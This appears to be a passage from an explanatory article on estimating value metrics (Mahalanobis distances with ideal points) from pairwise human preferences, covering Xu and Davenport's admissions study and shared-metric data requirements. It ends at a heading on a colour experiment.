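# Estimating a value metric from human preference data, and how it relates to learned reward models

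## What a value metric is and how choices between pairs bear on it

A value metric is a rule for measuring how far apart two outcomes are across several things that people care about. For example, an AI assistant's answer to a medical question can be more or less helpful, cautious, and fair to the people it discusses. Helpfulness, caution, and fairness are each a value dimension, meaning a way in which an outcome can be better or worse, expressed as a number. An outcome's numbers on all the dimensions make up its feature vector, which places the outcome as a point in a space with one axis per dimension.

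The feature vectors alone don't show whether missing the mark by two units of helpfulness is worse than missing it by two units of caution, or how either compares with missing by one unit on each. A value metric makes these comparisons possible by specifying how much a loss on one dimension counts relative to a loss on another, and whether losses that occur together count for more or less than they would separately. Hardly anyone could write down such a rule for their own preferences, but most people can say which of two options they prefer. The research problem is to infer the rule from many such choices.

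"Value metric" is not an established term. Closely related objects are studied under "metric learning" in work on recommendation systems and "spatial voting" in political science, and researchers in fairness and language model training have their own terms for them. The word "metric" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In mathematics, it means a distance function, which is zero between a point and itself, positive between different points, the same in both directions, and never greater between two points directly than by way of a third. In machine learning, it usually means a measure of a system's performance, such as the share of cases a classifier gets right. A value metric is a distance between outcomes, although performance measures can also contain value trade-offs, such as how many false alarms count as much as one missed case.

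### The matrix M

The most familiar distance is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between two feature vectors. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, argue that it describes people's preferences poorly because it treats all dimensions as equally important and doesn't let the preferred value on one dimension depend on another. In their example, a shoe buyer who likes a certain material at $50 might want a different material at $200. Under Euclidean distance, the best material is the same at every price.

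Their replacement is the Mahalanobis distance. For two feature vectors x and y it is

√[(x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)],

where M is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column for each dimension. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced a distance of this kind in 1936 for comparing skulls by their measurements, and in his use the matrix comes from the spread of the data. In preference research it stands for what people care about.

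With two dimensions the formula is short enough to read entry by entry. Write e₁ and e₂ for the differences between the two outcomes on the first and the second dimension. The squared distance is then

m₁₁e₁² + m₂₂e₂² + 2m₁₂e₁e₂.

The diagonal entries m₁₁ and m₂₂ are importance weights. If m₁₁ is 1 and m₂₂ is 2, a miss of one unit on the second dimension counts as much as a miss of √2 (about 1.4) units on the first. These weights depend on the units. If caution is rescaled from a ten-point to a hundred-point scale, its diagonal entry has to shrink by a factor of 100 to describe the same preferences. So unless the dimensions are measured in comparable units, a large diagonal entry is not evidence that people care about that dimension.

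The off-diagonal entry m₁₂ measures how the two dimensions interact. Political scientists use the same matrix to describe how voters weigh party platforms. In *Multidimensional Spatial Voting with Non-separable Preferences*, Stoetzer and Zittlau (2015) call preferences separable when every off-diagonal entry is zero, so that each dimension adds its own penalty regardless of the others. A positive entry makes two dimensions substitutes. Having too much of both then adds a larger penalty than the two excesses would separately, while too much of one partly makes up for too little of the other. A negative entry makes them complements, and the extra penalty applies when they deviate in opposite directions.

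M must also be positive definite, meaning that the squared distance between any two different points is above zero. In two dimensions, this requires positive diagonal entries whose product exceeds the square of the off-diagonal entry. Otherwise, the squared distance can be negative. For example, with diagonal entries 1 and 2 and an off-diagonal entry of 1.6, an outcome that differs from the ideal by (1, −1) has a squared distance of 1 + 2 − 3.2 = −0.2. The formula would then treat that outcome as closer to the ideal than the ideal itself, which has a squared distance of 0.

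Among voters, the interaction seems to matter enough to be worth estimating. Stoetzer and Zittlau fitted the full matrix to election data from the Netherlands, the United States and Germany and found that voters' preferences on economic and socio-cultural issues were not separable. They also simulated 16,500 sets of votes with known weights and showed that, when an interaction is present, a model that omits it can give biased or unreliable estimates of the diagonal weights. In their analysis, the bias arises when the platforms' positions on the two dimensions are correlated. Binding and Stoetzer (2022), in *Nonseparable preferences in the statistical analysis of roll call votes*, report a similar distortion for legislators. In their simulations, leaving out the interaction inflates the apparent weight of the main dimension and produces spurious correlations between legislators' positions.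 A set of AI responses in which the helpful ones also tend to be less cautious would meet the same statistical condition, so leaving the interaction out of M could bias the importance weights there too, although these studies are not evidence about how people judge AI responses.

### Ideal points

Ranking two outcomes by distance requires a reference point, usually taken from the ideal point model that the psychologist Clyde Coombs published in 1950. In this model, each person has an ideal point u in the same space as the options, representing the combination of features they would like best, and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. As Xu and Davenport point out, there need not be an actual option at u. In the notation of *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024), a person prefers x to x′ exactly when ρ(x, u) < ρ(x′, u), where ρ is the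 distance.

Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of his former teacher, explains the model with voters and candidates on a single left–right line. A voter to the left of all the candidates ranks them from left to right, and a voter to the right of them all ranks them from right to left. A voter in the middle favours the centre. Nobody on the line can prefer both the left and the right candidate to the one between them, because no point is closer to both outer candidates than to the middle one. People's preferences can differ, but the shared space limits which rankings can occur, so observed rankings could contradict the model.

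The same limits allow rankings to show which of two distances is larger, even when nobody has reported a distance. Suppose four candidates P, Q, R and S stand on the line in that order, and some voter prefers R to Q but also P to S. The first preference places the voter to the right of the midpoint between Q and R, and the second places the voter to the left of the midpoint between P and S. The Q–R midpoint must therefore lie to the left of the P–S midpoint, which implies that P and Q are closer together than R and S. Coombs called the systematic version of this reasoning unfolding. According to Tversky, it can also recover the order of the candidates along the line when the researcher does not already know it.

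On some value dimensions, people seem to prefer an extreme to any level in the middle. Tversky contrasts money, which everyone wants more of, and pain, which everyone wants less of, with temperature and risk, where people prefer different intermediate levels. People plausibly also prefer different intermediate levels of caution in an assistant's answers, but they may all want more honesty. The ideal point model can handle both kinds of dimension, because when the ideal point lies above the available range, an option with more of the value is always nearer to it.

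M also depends on which dimensions the researcher chooses. Coombs and his wife Lolagene Coombs, who studied fertility, asked people in many countries about the families they would like. They found that ideal points for the number of children and the balance between the sexes described the answers better than ideal points for the number of boys and the number of girls. Suppose people penalise deviations from their ideal total with weight α and deviations from their ideal balance (boys minus girls) with weight β, with no interaction. If the dimensions are instead the numbers of boys and girls, M has diagonal entries of α + β and an off-diagonal entry of α − β. An interaction between two dimensions can therefore be a sign that people are really thinking in terms of two others. For any M, the interactions vanish when the dimensions are its eigenvectors, which combine the original dimensions.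 Xu and Davenport interpret the eigenvectors as the ways in which features jointly affect preference, and the eigenvalues as the importance of each combination.

### From scores to choices

Read literally, the ideal point model leaves no room for error: the nearer option wins every time. Real people waver between options that are close in value and answer the same question differently on different days. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s, for ranking the players in a tournament). Every option i has a score sᵢ, and the probability that a person chooses i over j is

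1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of four points gives 0.98. To connect this to an ideal point u, we can set an option's score to minus its squared distance from u. Options near the ideal then have scores just below zero, and distant ones have large negative scores.

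The scores need not come from a distance, however. A scalar reward model, the kind normally used to train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives each response a single number. Engineers fit those numbers to raters' choices between pairs. The model has no explicit ideal point and no matrix M, so any trade-off the raters made between helpfulness and caution is implicit in that number.

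### Four responses

Suppose a rater compares four responses from an assistant on two dimensions, detail and caution. The rater's ideal is zero on both, so a value of 1 means one unit too much and −1 means one unit too little. Response a has two units too much detail and the right amount of caution. Response b has the right amount of detail and two units too much caution. Response c has one unit too much of each. Response d has one unit too much detail and one unit too little caution.

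| Response | Deviation from the ideal | Squared distance, equal weights | Squared distance, M = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 2]] |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| b | (0, 2) | 4 | 8 |
| c | (1, 1) | 2 | 4.6 |
| d | (1, −1) | 2 | 1.4 |

With equal weights, c and d tie for first, and a and b tie for last. The matrix M in the right-hand column breaks both ties and gives the order d, a, c, b. The sum is 1 + 2 + 1.6 = 4.6 for c and 1 + 2 − 1.6 = 1.4 for d.

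The diagonal and off-diagonal entries of M have different effects. Doubling the weight on caution is enough to separate a from b, but not c from d, which miss by the same amounts and differ only in direction. Without the interaction, c and d would both stand at 3, ahead of a. The off-diagonal 0.8 separates them and moves c below a. Someone might have this preference because detail and caveats both make an answer longer, so a surplus of both is tiresome, whereas a long answer with fewer caveats than usual may still read well.

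With minus the squared distance as the score, the Bradley–Terry model uses the last column to predict the rater's choices. Response a scores 4 points higher than b, so the rater chooses a over b with probability 0.98. It scores only 0.6 higher than c, so the probability of choosing a over c is 0.65. Response c scores 3.4 higher than b, and the rater chooses it over b with probability 0.97. Because the score differences must add up (0.6 + 3.4 = 4), we can predict how often the rater picks a over b from how often they pick a over c and c over b, then check the prediction against new answers.

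Squaring the distance is a modelling choice. Stoetzer and Zittlau use minus the unsquared distance in their voting model. Doing the same here keeps the four responses in the same order but changes the probabilities considerably, to 0.70 for a over b and 0.54 for a over c. Two researchers who agree on M could therefore still expect different amounts of inconsistency in the choices.

When dimensions interact, one response can be at least as close to the ideal as another on every dimension and still be farther from it overall. If the surplus of detail stays at two units, as in response a, the best level of caution is −0.8 rather than zero. A response at (2, −0.8) has a squared distance of 2.72, compared with 4 for a. Stoetzer and Zittlau illustrate the same effect with two party platforms that are equally far from a voter on economic policy. The first matches the voter's social views exactly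 and the second does not, yet with ones on the diagonal and an interaction of 0.5, the voter prefers the second. The shoe buyer's favourite material depends on the price for the same reason.

### Working backwards from the choices

The example started with the ideal point u and M and derived the choices from them. A researcher estimating a value metric knows the choices and (usually) the feature vectors, and has to infer M and u. This would be far easier if people could state precisely how much they liked each option, because the researcher could infer distances from the ratings. Xu and Davenport note that people find it much easier to say which of two items they prefer. However, each of these answers gives only the sign of a difference between two distances.

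Estimation is easier when the researcher knows the ideal point and only the matrix, [[p, q], [q, r]], is unknown. If the rater consistently ranks the four responses d, a, c, b, as before, preferring a to b implies p < r, so caution weighs more than detail. Preferring d to c implies q > 0, and preferring a to c implies 3p < r + 2q, which constrains the weights and the interaction jointly. Each choice rules out some matrices, but many remain. For example, [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 3]] yields the same ranking as the original M. More pairs, especially nearly tied ones, would narrow the range.

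One thing that choices without error can never fix is the overall size of M. As Xu and Davenport observe, multiplying the whole matrix by a positive constant leaves every ranking unchanged. Wavering helps here. Under the Bradley–Terry model, halving M in the example lowers the probability of choosing a over b from 0.98 to 0.88, so how consistently a rater chooses carries information about scale. (This works only because the model fixes the amount of randomness in advance. If that were unknown as well, the two would be impossible to tell apart.)

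In practice the ideal point is also unknown, which makes the problem harder. Suppose the four responses keep the same coordinates, but zero is now only the origin of the scale, not necessarily what the rater wants. A rater with equal weights, no interaction, and an ideal point at (1, −0.5) likes more detail and less caution than the origin represents. The squared distances from this ideal point are 1.25 for a, 7.25 for b, 2.25 for c and 0.25 for d, so the order is again d, a, c, b. All six choices among the four responses therefore fit both this rater and one whose ideal point is zero, but who weighs the dimensions unequally and dislikes the combination of too much detail and too much caution.

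Comparing d with a fifth response at (0, 0) would distinguish the two raters. The rater whose ideal is the origin would choose the new response, while the rater whose ideal is (1, −0.5) would still choose d. The difficulty therefore depends on which options the researcher offers as well as how many choices the raters make, and even many choices among badly placed options can fail to resolve it.

In a triplet comparison, the researcher shows three items and asks whether A is more similar to B or to C, so the reference point, A, is known. Wang and colleagues describe a preference between two options as a triplet comparison whose reference item, the person's ideal point, is hidden. Preferences are therefore weaker evidence about M than similarity judgements. But they are much more plentiful, since a company can often infer them from what its users click on or buy, while collecting similarity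 judgements usually requires asking people.

The metric M can be specific to each person or shared by a group. A separate matrix for each person would be the most faithful description, but it would require the most answers from each. Stoetzer and Zittlau assume one matrix for the whole electorate and let only the ideal points differ, and *One for All* (2022) makes the same assumption about the users of a recommendation system. This assumption implies that people who want different things still agree about how the dimensions trade off against one another. That is a substantial claim about values, and it might hold for shoes but fail for caution and fairness.

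## One decision-maker: the metric behind a university's admissions decisions

The simplest case to estimate is a single decision-maker, with one ideal point and one matrix. Xu and Davenport wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, their method was the first to recover both from pairwise preferences. Most earlier methods needed a known reference point or answers to harder questions, such as which of two pairs of items is more similar. Xu and Davenport tested their method on simulated raters and then on records from their own university, Georgia Tech, where they treated the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering as the rater and its PhD applicants as the options.

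### Separating the metric from the ideal point

M and u are hard to estimate together because they multiply each other. Written out, the squared distance between an option x and the ideal point is

xᵀMx − 2xᵀMu + uᵀMu.

The last term is the most tangled, since it contains M once and u twice. But it doesn't involve x, so it is the same for every option, and subtracting the squared distance of a second option y removes it:

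xᵀMx − yᵀMy − 2(x − y)ᵀMu.

If v stands for the product Mu, this expression is linear in the entries of M and v. Each entry is multiplied by a number that the researcher can calculate from the two feature vectors, and a choice between x and y gives the sign of the sum. There are five unknowns in two dimensions, three in M and two in v, and 20 in five dimensions. A researcher who has M and v can solve Mu = v for the ideal point u.

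In the earlier example, responses c and d are at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The squared distance of c minus that of d is 4q − 4v₂, where q is the off-diagonal entry of M and v₂ is the caution entry of v, so a rater prefers d to c exactly when q is greater than v₂. Both raters who ranked the four responses identically met this condition, one with q = 0.8 and v₂ = 0, the other with q = 0 and v₂ = −0.5. Comparing d with the fifth response, at (0, 0), distinguishes the two raters because it combines the same unknowns in different proportions.

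This cancellation also occurs in economists' models of consumer choice. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the documentation for software that fits such models, describes it as a location shift, in which adding the same constant to the utility of every alternative leaves the decision unchanged.

### Fitting the choices

If the researcher could observe the differences in squared distance themselves, and not only their signs, estimating M would be a matter of solving linear equations. Xu and Davenport start from this easier problem and use it to eliminate u. They stack the comparisons into a matrix R, with one row x − y for each, and derive the condition

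(I − RR†)(a − δ) = 0.

Here δ lists the differences in squared distance, a lists the corresponding values of xᵀMx − yᵀMy, and R† is the pseudoinverse of R, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square. Multiplying by I − RR† removes whatever some choice of ideal point could account for. The condition requires the remainder to be zero, and u no longer appears in it.

Real choices reveal only signs, so the method searches for a matrix M and a squared distance for each option that nearly satisfy this condition and also reproduce the choices. The hinge loss measures how well they reproduce the choices. It is zero when the rejected option's squared distance from the ideal exceeds the chosen option's by at least one unit, and it grows linearly as this lead falls below one. A lead of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6, and a lead of −1, where the model predicts the wrong choice, gives a loss of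 2. Requiring a lead of one unit also prevents all the distances from shrinking to zero.

Raters make mistakes and feature vectors can be inaccurate, so Xu and Davenport let each comparison violate the condition but penalise the size of the violation. They also penalise large entries in M and large distances. They require M to be positive semidefinite, so squared distances can't be negative, but the distance along some direction can be zero. These choices make the problem convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and standard software can find it. Estimating u then takes only a least-squares calculation with a small stabilising penalty.

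The result can serve as a starting point. Xu and Davenport also try putting the estimated u back into the original equation and re-estimating M and u in turn until the estimates settle. For raters who answer inconsistently, they propose replacing the hinge loss with the Bradley–Terry penalty log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is the chosen option's lead, but all their experiments use the hinge loss.

### What the choices leave open

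Xu and Davenport show that rescaling M changes neither the ranking nor the estimated ideal point. With the hinge loss, the size of the estimated matrix depends on the researcher's choice of a one-unit lead and penalties, so only the ratios between its entries describe the rater.

Bradley–Terry noise determines the scale of M only if the rater's consistency is known. Suppose consistency is measured by a factor κ that multiplies every difference in squared distance before it enters the logistic function. The choice probabilities then depend only on the product κM, so a rater with κ = 2 and matrix M has the same choice probabilities as one with κ = 1 and matrix 2M. An estimated matrix twice as large as another committee's is therefore no evidence that the committee's members care twice as much.

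Choices also can't determine the ideal point along a direction to which M gives no weight. If a rater gives caution no weight, every level of caution suits them equally well. Xu and Davenport prove that, for a given M, the ideal point is identifiable (unlimited data would determine it) if and only if M is positive definite.

When M gives a direction small but nonzero weight, the ideal point is identifiable but hard to estimate along that direction. Xu and Davenport argue that the error hardly affects the person's preferences, so they measure errors in u with the Mahalanobis distance. This works well for predicting choices, but it can hide a large error in the estimate of what someone would like best. An error of five units along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 counts the same as an error of half a unit along one with eigenvalue 1.

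The eigenvectors also make M hard to interpret. If two eigenvalues are equal, the rater weighs every direction in a plane equally, so any two perpendicular directions in that plane can serve as the eigenvectors. If the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the estimated eigenvectors by a large angle. The matrix and the rankings barely change, but a description of the rater based on the eigenvectors may change completely.

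### Simulated raters

For each simulation, Xu and Davenport placed 100 items at random in a space of 2, 5 or 10 dimensions and drew a random ideal point and matrix. They gave the method between 10 and 500 of the 4,950 possible comparisons, all answered without error, and ran 100 trials at each setting. The estimates were poor with few comparisons, but as the number grew, the median errors in the ideal point and the eigenvectors fell towards zero in all three spaces, and the method found nearly all of the ten items closest to the ideal point. Its ranking of all 100 items improved more slowly, because many items were almost the same distance from the ideal point.

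They also compared their method, in two dimensions, with two others that assume Euclidean distance. Their method recovered the ideal point, the ranking and the top ten items more accurately when the true metric was not Euclidean. Estimating M reduced accuracy very little when the true metric was Euclidean. This is a good reason to include interactions by default, at least when the dimensions are few and the answers reliable.

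Alternating between M and u helped only with a moderate amount of data. In five dimensions it made little difference below 40 comparisons or above 200, but between those numbers it reduced the error in the ideal point by nearly 60%. Xu and Davenport stopped each run when this error stopped changing. That rule requires knowing the true ideal point, so a researcher with real raters would need a different one.

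These conditions suited the method. The simulated raters followed the model without error, and Xu and Davenport discarded random matrices that gave almost no weight to some direction. They also drew the ideal point from the middle of the space, with items on every side of it. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the noiseless case is less relevant in practice.

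### The admissions records

The larger of the two real datasets covers 3,789 applicants. The school admitted 191 with a fellowship and 530 without one, and denied the rest. The features are the applicant's grade point average (GPA), letters of recommendation, and scores on the three sections of the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a standardised test for graduate school. The letters are rated from 0 to 3, and Xu and Davenport took the exponential of each applicant's average rating, which gives a number between 1 and about 20.

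After the researchers removed incomplete records, 3,305 applicants remained. From these, they used 33 fellowship recipients, 33 other admitted applicants and 34 denied applicants. They assumed that the school preferred each fellowship recipient to everyone in the other two groups, and each of the other admitted applicants to everyone it denied. This gives 33 × 67 + 33 × 34 = 3,333 comparisons. This count overstates the evidence, because every comparison follows from the same 100 decisions, and the model fits 20 unknowns to them.

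The table gives the learned ideal point. The weights in the last column are approximate diagonal entries of M, calculated from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues that Xu and Davenport report.

| Feature | Possible range | Learned ideal | Approximate weight in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPA | up to 4.0 | 4.06 | 1,970 |
| GRE writing | 0 to 6 | 4.68 | 1,960 |
| Letters | 1 to 20.09 | 15.28 | 1,180 |
| GRE quantitative | 130 to 170 | 162.50 | 800 |
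| GRE verbal | 130 to 170 | 158.08 | 350 |

Xu and Davenport had expected GPA, writing and letters to matter most and the verbal score least, because applicants in all three groups had similar verbal and quantitative scores. They report that the learned metric confirms this order, but that depends on whether they put the scores on a common scale before fitting. They describe how they cleaned the scores but don't mention rescaling them. If they used the scores as listed in the table, a ten-point gap on the verbal section would count about 70 times as much as a gap of half a grade point, and the verbal score would be among the most important features.

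Their account of the interactions is also uncertain. They name a weighted difference and a weighted sum of GPA and GRE writing as the two most important combinations. Their eigenvalues are 1,991 and 1,971, only 1% apart, so the eigenvectors are close to arbitrary. Multiplying the matrix back out gives an off-diagonal entry for GPA and writing that is less than 1% of either diagonal entry. The two features therefore hardly interact in this fit, although Xu and Davenport report some interaction when they fit the pair on its own.

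The interaction between the verbal and quantitative scores is larger, with an off-diagonal entry of roughly −165. Xu and Davenport interpret this to mean that an applicant with a slightly lower quantitative score needs a much higher verbal score to compensate. But the negative sign limits how much a higher verbal score can help. If the fit put both sections on the same scale, the best verbal score for an applicant ten points below the quantitative ideal is about five points below the verbal ideal. Every verbal point above that level would count against the applicant, which seems an unlikely way for a committee to reason.

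An obvious test would be to predict the school's decisions on the 3,205 complete applications not used in the fit. Xu and Davenport do not report this test. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Learning With and Without Human Feedback* (2024), presents the experiments again but does not report it either.

The smaller dataset comes closer to a test of prediction. It contains 88 applicants with scores from 1 (best) to 10, including a strict order for the top 11, and has the same features except for the letters. Xu and Davenport fitted the model to random subsets of the 2,610 pairs of applicants with different scores and averaged the results over 20 trials. With under 20% of the pairs, the method identified over 90% of the top 17 and top 22 applicants and over 80% of the top 11. Picking 22 applicants at random would include a quarter of the top 22 on average.

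This shows that the method can fill in missing comparisons among applicants it has already seen. Even with 20% of the pairs, each applicant appears in about 12 comparisons on average, so none is really new to the model. The method also estimates a separate distance for every applicant, and slack lets those distances differ from the ones M and u imply, so a ranking taken directly from them would be a weaker test of the metric. Xu and Davenport also don't compare the method with a simpler rule, such as a weighted sum of the scores. The same NeurIPS reviewer similarly complained that the method's usefulness is hard to judge when they compare it only with itself on the admissions data.

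With all 2,610 pairs, the learned metric has no meaningful interactions, so it doesn't support the idea that this school's preferences need off-diagonal entries. GPA and GRE writing come first with roughly equal eigenvalues, followed by the quantitative score and then the verbal score. This order matches the one from the larger dataset.

### Missing criteria

Taken literally, the ideal point in the table means that the school would rather admit someone with a verbal score of 158 than someone with a perfect 170. If the other scores are at their ideals, a 170 counts the same as a 146, because both are 12 points from 158. Similarly, a perfect average of 3 on the letters counts the same as an average of about 2.35. Xu and Davenport had expected the best value of every feature to be its maximum.

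Their explanation is that the committee judged applicants on many criteria missing from the data. Large groups of denied applicants had higher average GRE scores than some of the fellowship recipients, which could make the school appear to favour lower scores.

A small calculation shows how an omitted dimension can have this effect. Suppose a committee gives equal weight to test scores and research experience, with no interaction, and wants both to be as high as possible. Write e₁ and e₂ for an applicant's deviations from the two maximums. Suppose also that people with weaker test scores tend to apply only if they have done more research, so that e₂ = −2 − e₁ for the applicants in the pool. The true squared distance is

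e₁² + (−2 − e₁)² = 2(e₁ + 1)² + 2.

A researcher who has only the test scores will estimate an ideal one unit below the maximum and a weight of 2 instead of 1. Both estimates misdescribe what the committee values, but they predict its choices perfectly within this pool. The predictions would fail in a pool where test scores and research experience had a different relationship.

The same problem affects one of the uses that Xu and Davenport suggest. Someone could use an estimated metric to check whether race, gender or religion influences an evaluator's decisions, then rank the applicants again with a metric that gives those factors no weight. Xu and Davenport caution that their method provides no confidence intervals, that a pattern in a small dataset may be due to chance, and that an apparent influence may come from a correlation with something unobserved. The calculation suggests another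 reason for caution, because when the data omit a factor, some of its weight moves to the features that correlate with it. Deleting gender from the metric would therefore not remove any influence that the committee's preferences about gender had already had on the weights of other features.

### When more is always better

Even with complete data, an ideal point is an awkward way to describe preferences for grades or test scores. Placing the ideal above the available range orders the options correctly along a single dimension, but it causes a problem with M.

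Suppose the committee computes a weighted sum of the scores, wᵀx, and always prefers the higher total. Take any positive definite matrix N, however it weighs the features, and a small positive number ε. Set M = εN and place the ideal point at u = N⁻¹w/(2ε), which is very far away. Apart from a constant, minus the squared distance is then

wᵀx − ε xᵀNx.

As ε shrinks, the second term vanishes and the model's choices approach the committee's, whatever N was. Such a committee's choices therefore provide no information about the relative weights or interactions in M. They do provide information about the weights the committee uses, but those are given by the product Mu, which equals w/2, not by the eigenvalues of M.

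Xu and Davenport's results show signs of this. When they fitted the model to GPA and quantitative scores alone, the ideal GPA was 35. They describe an out-of-range ideal as a sign of an extremely strong preference for a feature, and suggest treating it as a preference for the highest possible score. Treating it that way is reasonable, but the distance to the ideal depends more on the shape of a preference than on its strength. With an ideal of 35, improving a GPA from 2 to 3 reduces the squared deviation by 65, and improving it from 3 to 4 reduces it by 63, so each grade point is worth almost the same. With an ideal of 4.06, the reductions are 3.12 and 1.12, so the first improvement is worth nearly three times as much as the second. The same university's records can produce either steady or sharply diminishing returns to grades, depending on which other features are in the model.

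Statisticians have tried to combine the two kinds of preference in one model, giving some raters an ideal point and others a direction in which more is always better. *VIPSCAL* (2005), which introduces an algorithm for this, warns against assuming that such a direction can replace a distant ideal point. The algorithm still produced degenerate solutions, which fit the data numerically but revealed little about the raters' preferences. For a value metric, it might be safer to choose between the two forms for each dimension. Honesty could be a simple weighted term, while dimensions such as caution could have an ideal point.

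A more flexible model drops the assumption that preference falls off in the same way on either side of a single point. *Representer Theorems for Metric and Preference Learning* develops a nonlinear method that significantly outperforms basic ideal point methods on real ranking data. This method is likely to be harder to interpret, because the learned distance can no longer be summarized by one weight per feature and one interaction per pair of features.

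### Decisions in place of answers

Xu and Davenport inferred the Georgia Tech committee's preferences between applicants from its decisions, rather than asking the committee to compare them. An advantage of using decisions is that the committee had to live with the results, whereas a survey rater does not. But decisions also reflect circumstances. A school that has run out of places may turn down someone it would gladly have admitted, and it may award fellowships for reasons that have little to do with the applicants' relative strength.

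Constructing pairs from three categories also hides any indecision. If the committee debated two borderline applicants for an hour and then admitted one of them, the records look the same as if the choice had been easy. The 3,333 comparisons can't contradict one another, because they all follow from one ordering of the three categories. In a direct survey, researchers could present the same pair twice and check whether the answer changed.

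The 100 applicants form 4,950 pairs, but the data leave out the 1,617 pairs in which both applicants received the same decision. Many of these would be close calls, which are the comparisons most likely to narrow down M. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) classes Xu and Davenport's algorithm as passive because it works with whatever comparisons are available. Xu and Davenport expect that choosing comparisons adaptively would greatly reduce the number needed, as it does for Euclidean distances.

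Committee members may also have different ideal points. One might want stronger research and another better grades, but the records contain only their joint decision. If each member answered separately, a researcher could estimate each member's ideal point and test whether one matrix fits them all. *One for All* takes this approach with many raters.

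## Many people with few answers each: how much data a shared metric needs

A committee's records can yield thousands of comparisons, but most people who compare AI responses answer only a handful of questions. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, give the example of LM Arena, where visitors vote between two language models' answers to the same prompt. In a dataset from January 2024, 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Three votes are too few to estimate a person's matrix and ideal point. Pooling many people's votes might help, but only if those people have something in common. *One for All*, by Gregory Canal and three colleagues, assumes that they share the matrix M and differ only in their ideal points.

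### One matrix, many ideal points

Up to a constant, the squared distance between an option x and the ideal point of rater k is

xᵀMx + xᵀvₖ, where vₖ = −2Muₖ.

(This vₖ is −2 times the v in the admissions example.) The first term is the same for everyone, so any two raters' squared distances differ only by a weighted sum of the features.

Two people can share M and still want opposite things. They can also both want as much helpfulness and honesty as possible but weigh them differently, because when ideal points are very distant, those weights come from vₖ. But a shared M doesn't allow one person to find long answers with many caveats doubly tiresome while another thinks longer answers should have more caveats. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it also implies that people with the same ideal point answer equally consistently, since a more consistent rater would look like one with a larger M.

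The main argument for sharing M is that people who like different films still tend to agree about which films are alike. Both Canal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues cite research on such agreement. Sharing also spreads the answers needed to estimate M over the whole crowd and gives the researcher one matrix to interpret instead of thousands.

Canal and colleagues concede that people almost certainly differ in how they judge similarity and preference. A shared matrix may then fit the majority and describe everyone else poorly, which is a nuisance in film recommendations but could do harm in medical ones. They recommend checking how well the model predicts the choices of the worst-served person or subgroup, because average accuracy mostly reflects the majority. A compromise is to sort people into groups and learn a separate metric for each, as a study described in *Metric Learning in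 an RKHS* does with triplet comparisons. However, each extra group adds another matrix of unknowns.

### Counting the unknowns

With d dimensions, M has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, because it is symmetric. Each rater's ideal point adds d more unknowns. The count is simplest if we assume that raters report the exact difference between the two squared distances, not just which option they prefer, though nobody can really do this. Each answer then gives one linear equation, so K raters must together supply at least d(d + 1)/2 + dK answers.

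| Dimensions | Entries in M | Answers from a lone rater | Answers each from 100 raters | Different options needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.03 | 6 |
| 10 | 55 | 65 | 10.55 | 66 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 5,150 | 150.5 | 5,151 |
| 4,096 | 8,390,656 | 8,394,752 | 88,003 | 8,394,753 |

In ten dimensions, pooling reduces the number of answers each rater must give from 65 to about 10.6, since 100 raters share 1,055 unknowns. The last row uses a common size for the vectors that language models compute internally. At that size, M alone has more than eight million entries, so each of the 100 raters would still have to give more than 80,000 answers.

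However many raters there are, each must give at least d answers, because other people's answers can't locate that rater's ideal point. If a rater gives exactly d answers, all of them go toward locating the ideal point and none help estimate M. Each further answer can contribute one equation about M alone. In ten dimensions, 55 raters with 11 answers each would be just enough.

The last column shows the minimum number of different options the raters must compare. Canal and colleagues prove that M cannot be identified with fewer than d(d + 1)/2 + d + 1 options, however many raters there are. With 10 features, that means 66 AI responses, which are easy to find, but a university with 4,096 features per applicant would need over eight million applicants.

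Canal and colleagues show that these minimums are attainable by constructing a set of questions that meets them exactly, in which each new comparison includes an option that earlier ones left out. They also give a counterexample in which the right number of questions isn't enough. They prove that a constant multiple of the minimum is enough for one rater if the researcher picks pairs at random, and they conjecture something similar for many raters.

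### Fitting yes/no answers

With yes/no answers, Canal and colleagues choose M and all the vₖ together to minimise the average hinge or logistic loss over everyone's answers. As with a single rater, working with vₖ instead of uₖ makes the problem convex. Limits on the size of M and each vₖ reduce overfitting.

Their first guarantee is about prediction. If the researcher draws pairs and raters at random, the fitted model's expected loss exceeds the lowest loss possible within the limits by an amount of order

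√((d² + Kd)/N),

where N is the total number of answers and logarithmic factors are left out. Keeping this excess small takes on the order of d + d²/K answers per rater, which agrees with the count for exact answers.

The constants in the full bound, however, are large. With ten dimensions, 100 raters and the sizes that Canal and colleagues suggest for M and vₖ, the largest term falls to 0.1 only after about 130 million answers, or 1.3 million per rater. For comparison, pure guessing has a logistic loss of 0.69. Worst-case bounds are usually very loose, so this one is useful for seeing how the need for data grows, but not for deciding how many raters to hire.

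A model can predict choices well without having the right M. To guarantee that the estimate approaches the true matrix, Canal and colleagues assume a known function, such as the logistic, that converts differences in squared distance into choice probabilities. They prove a bound on the squared error in M that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the (unsquared) error that the bound allows takes 16 times as many answers. The bound also depends on how varied the options are, and the paper leaves open how this factor changes with the number of dimensions.

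### An experiment with colours

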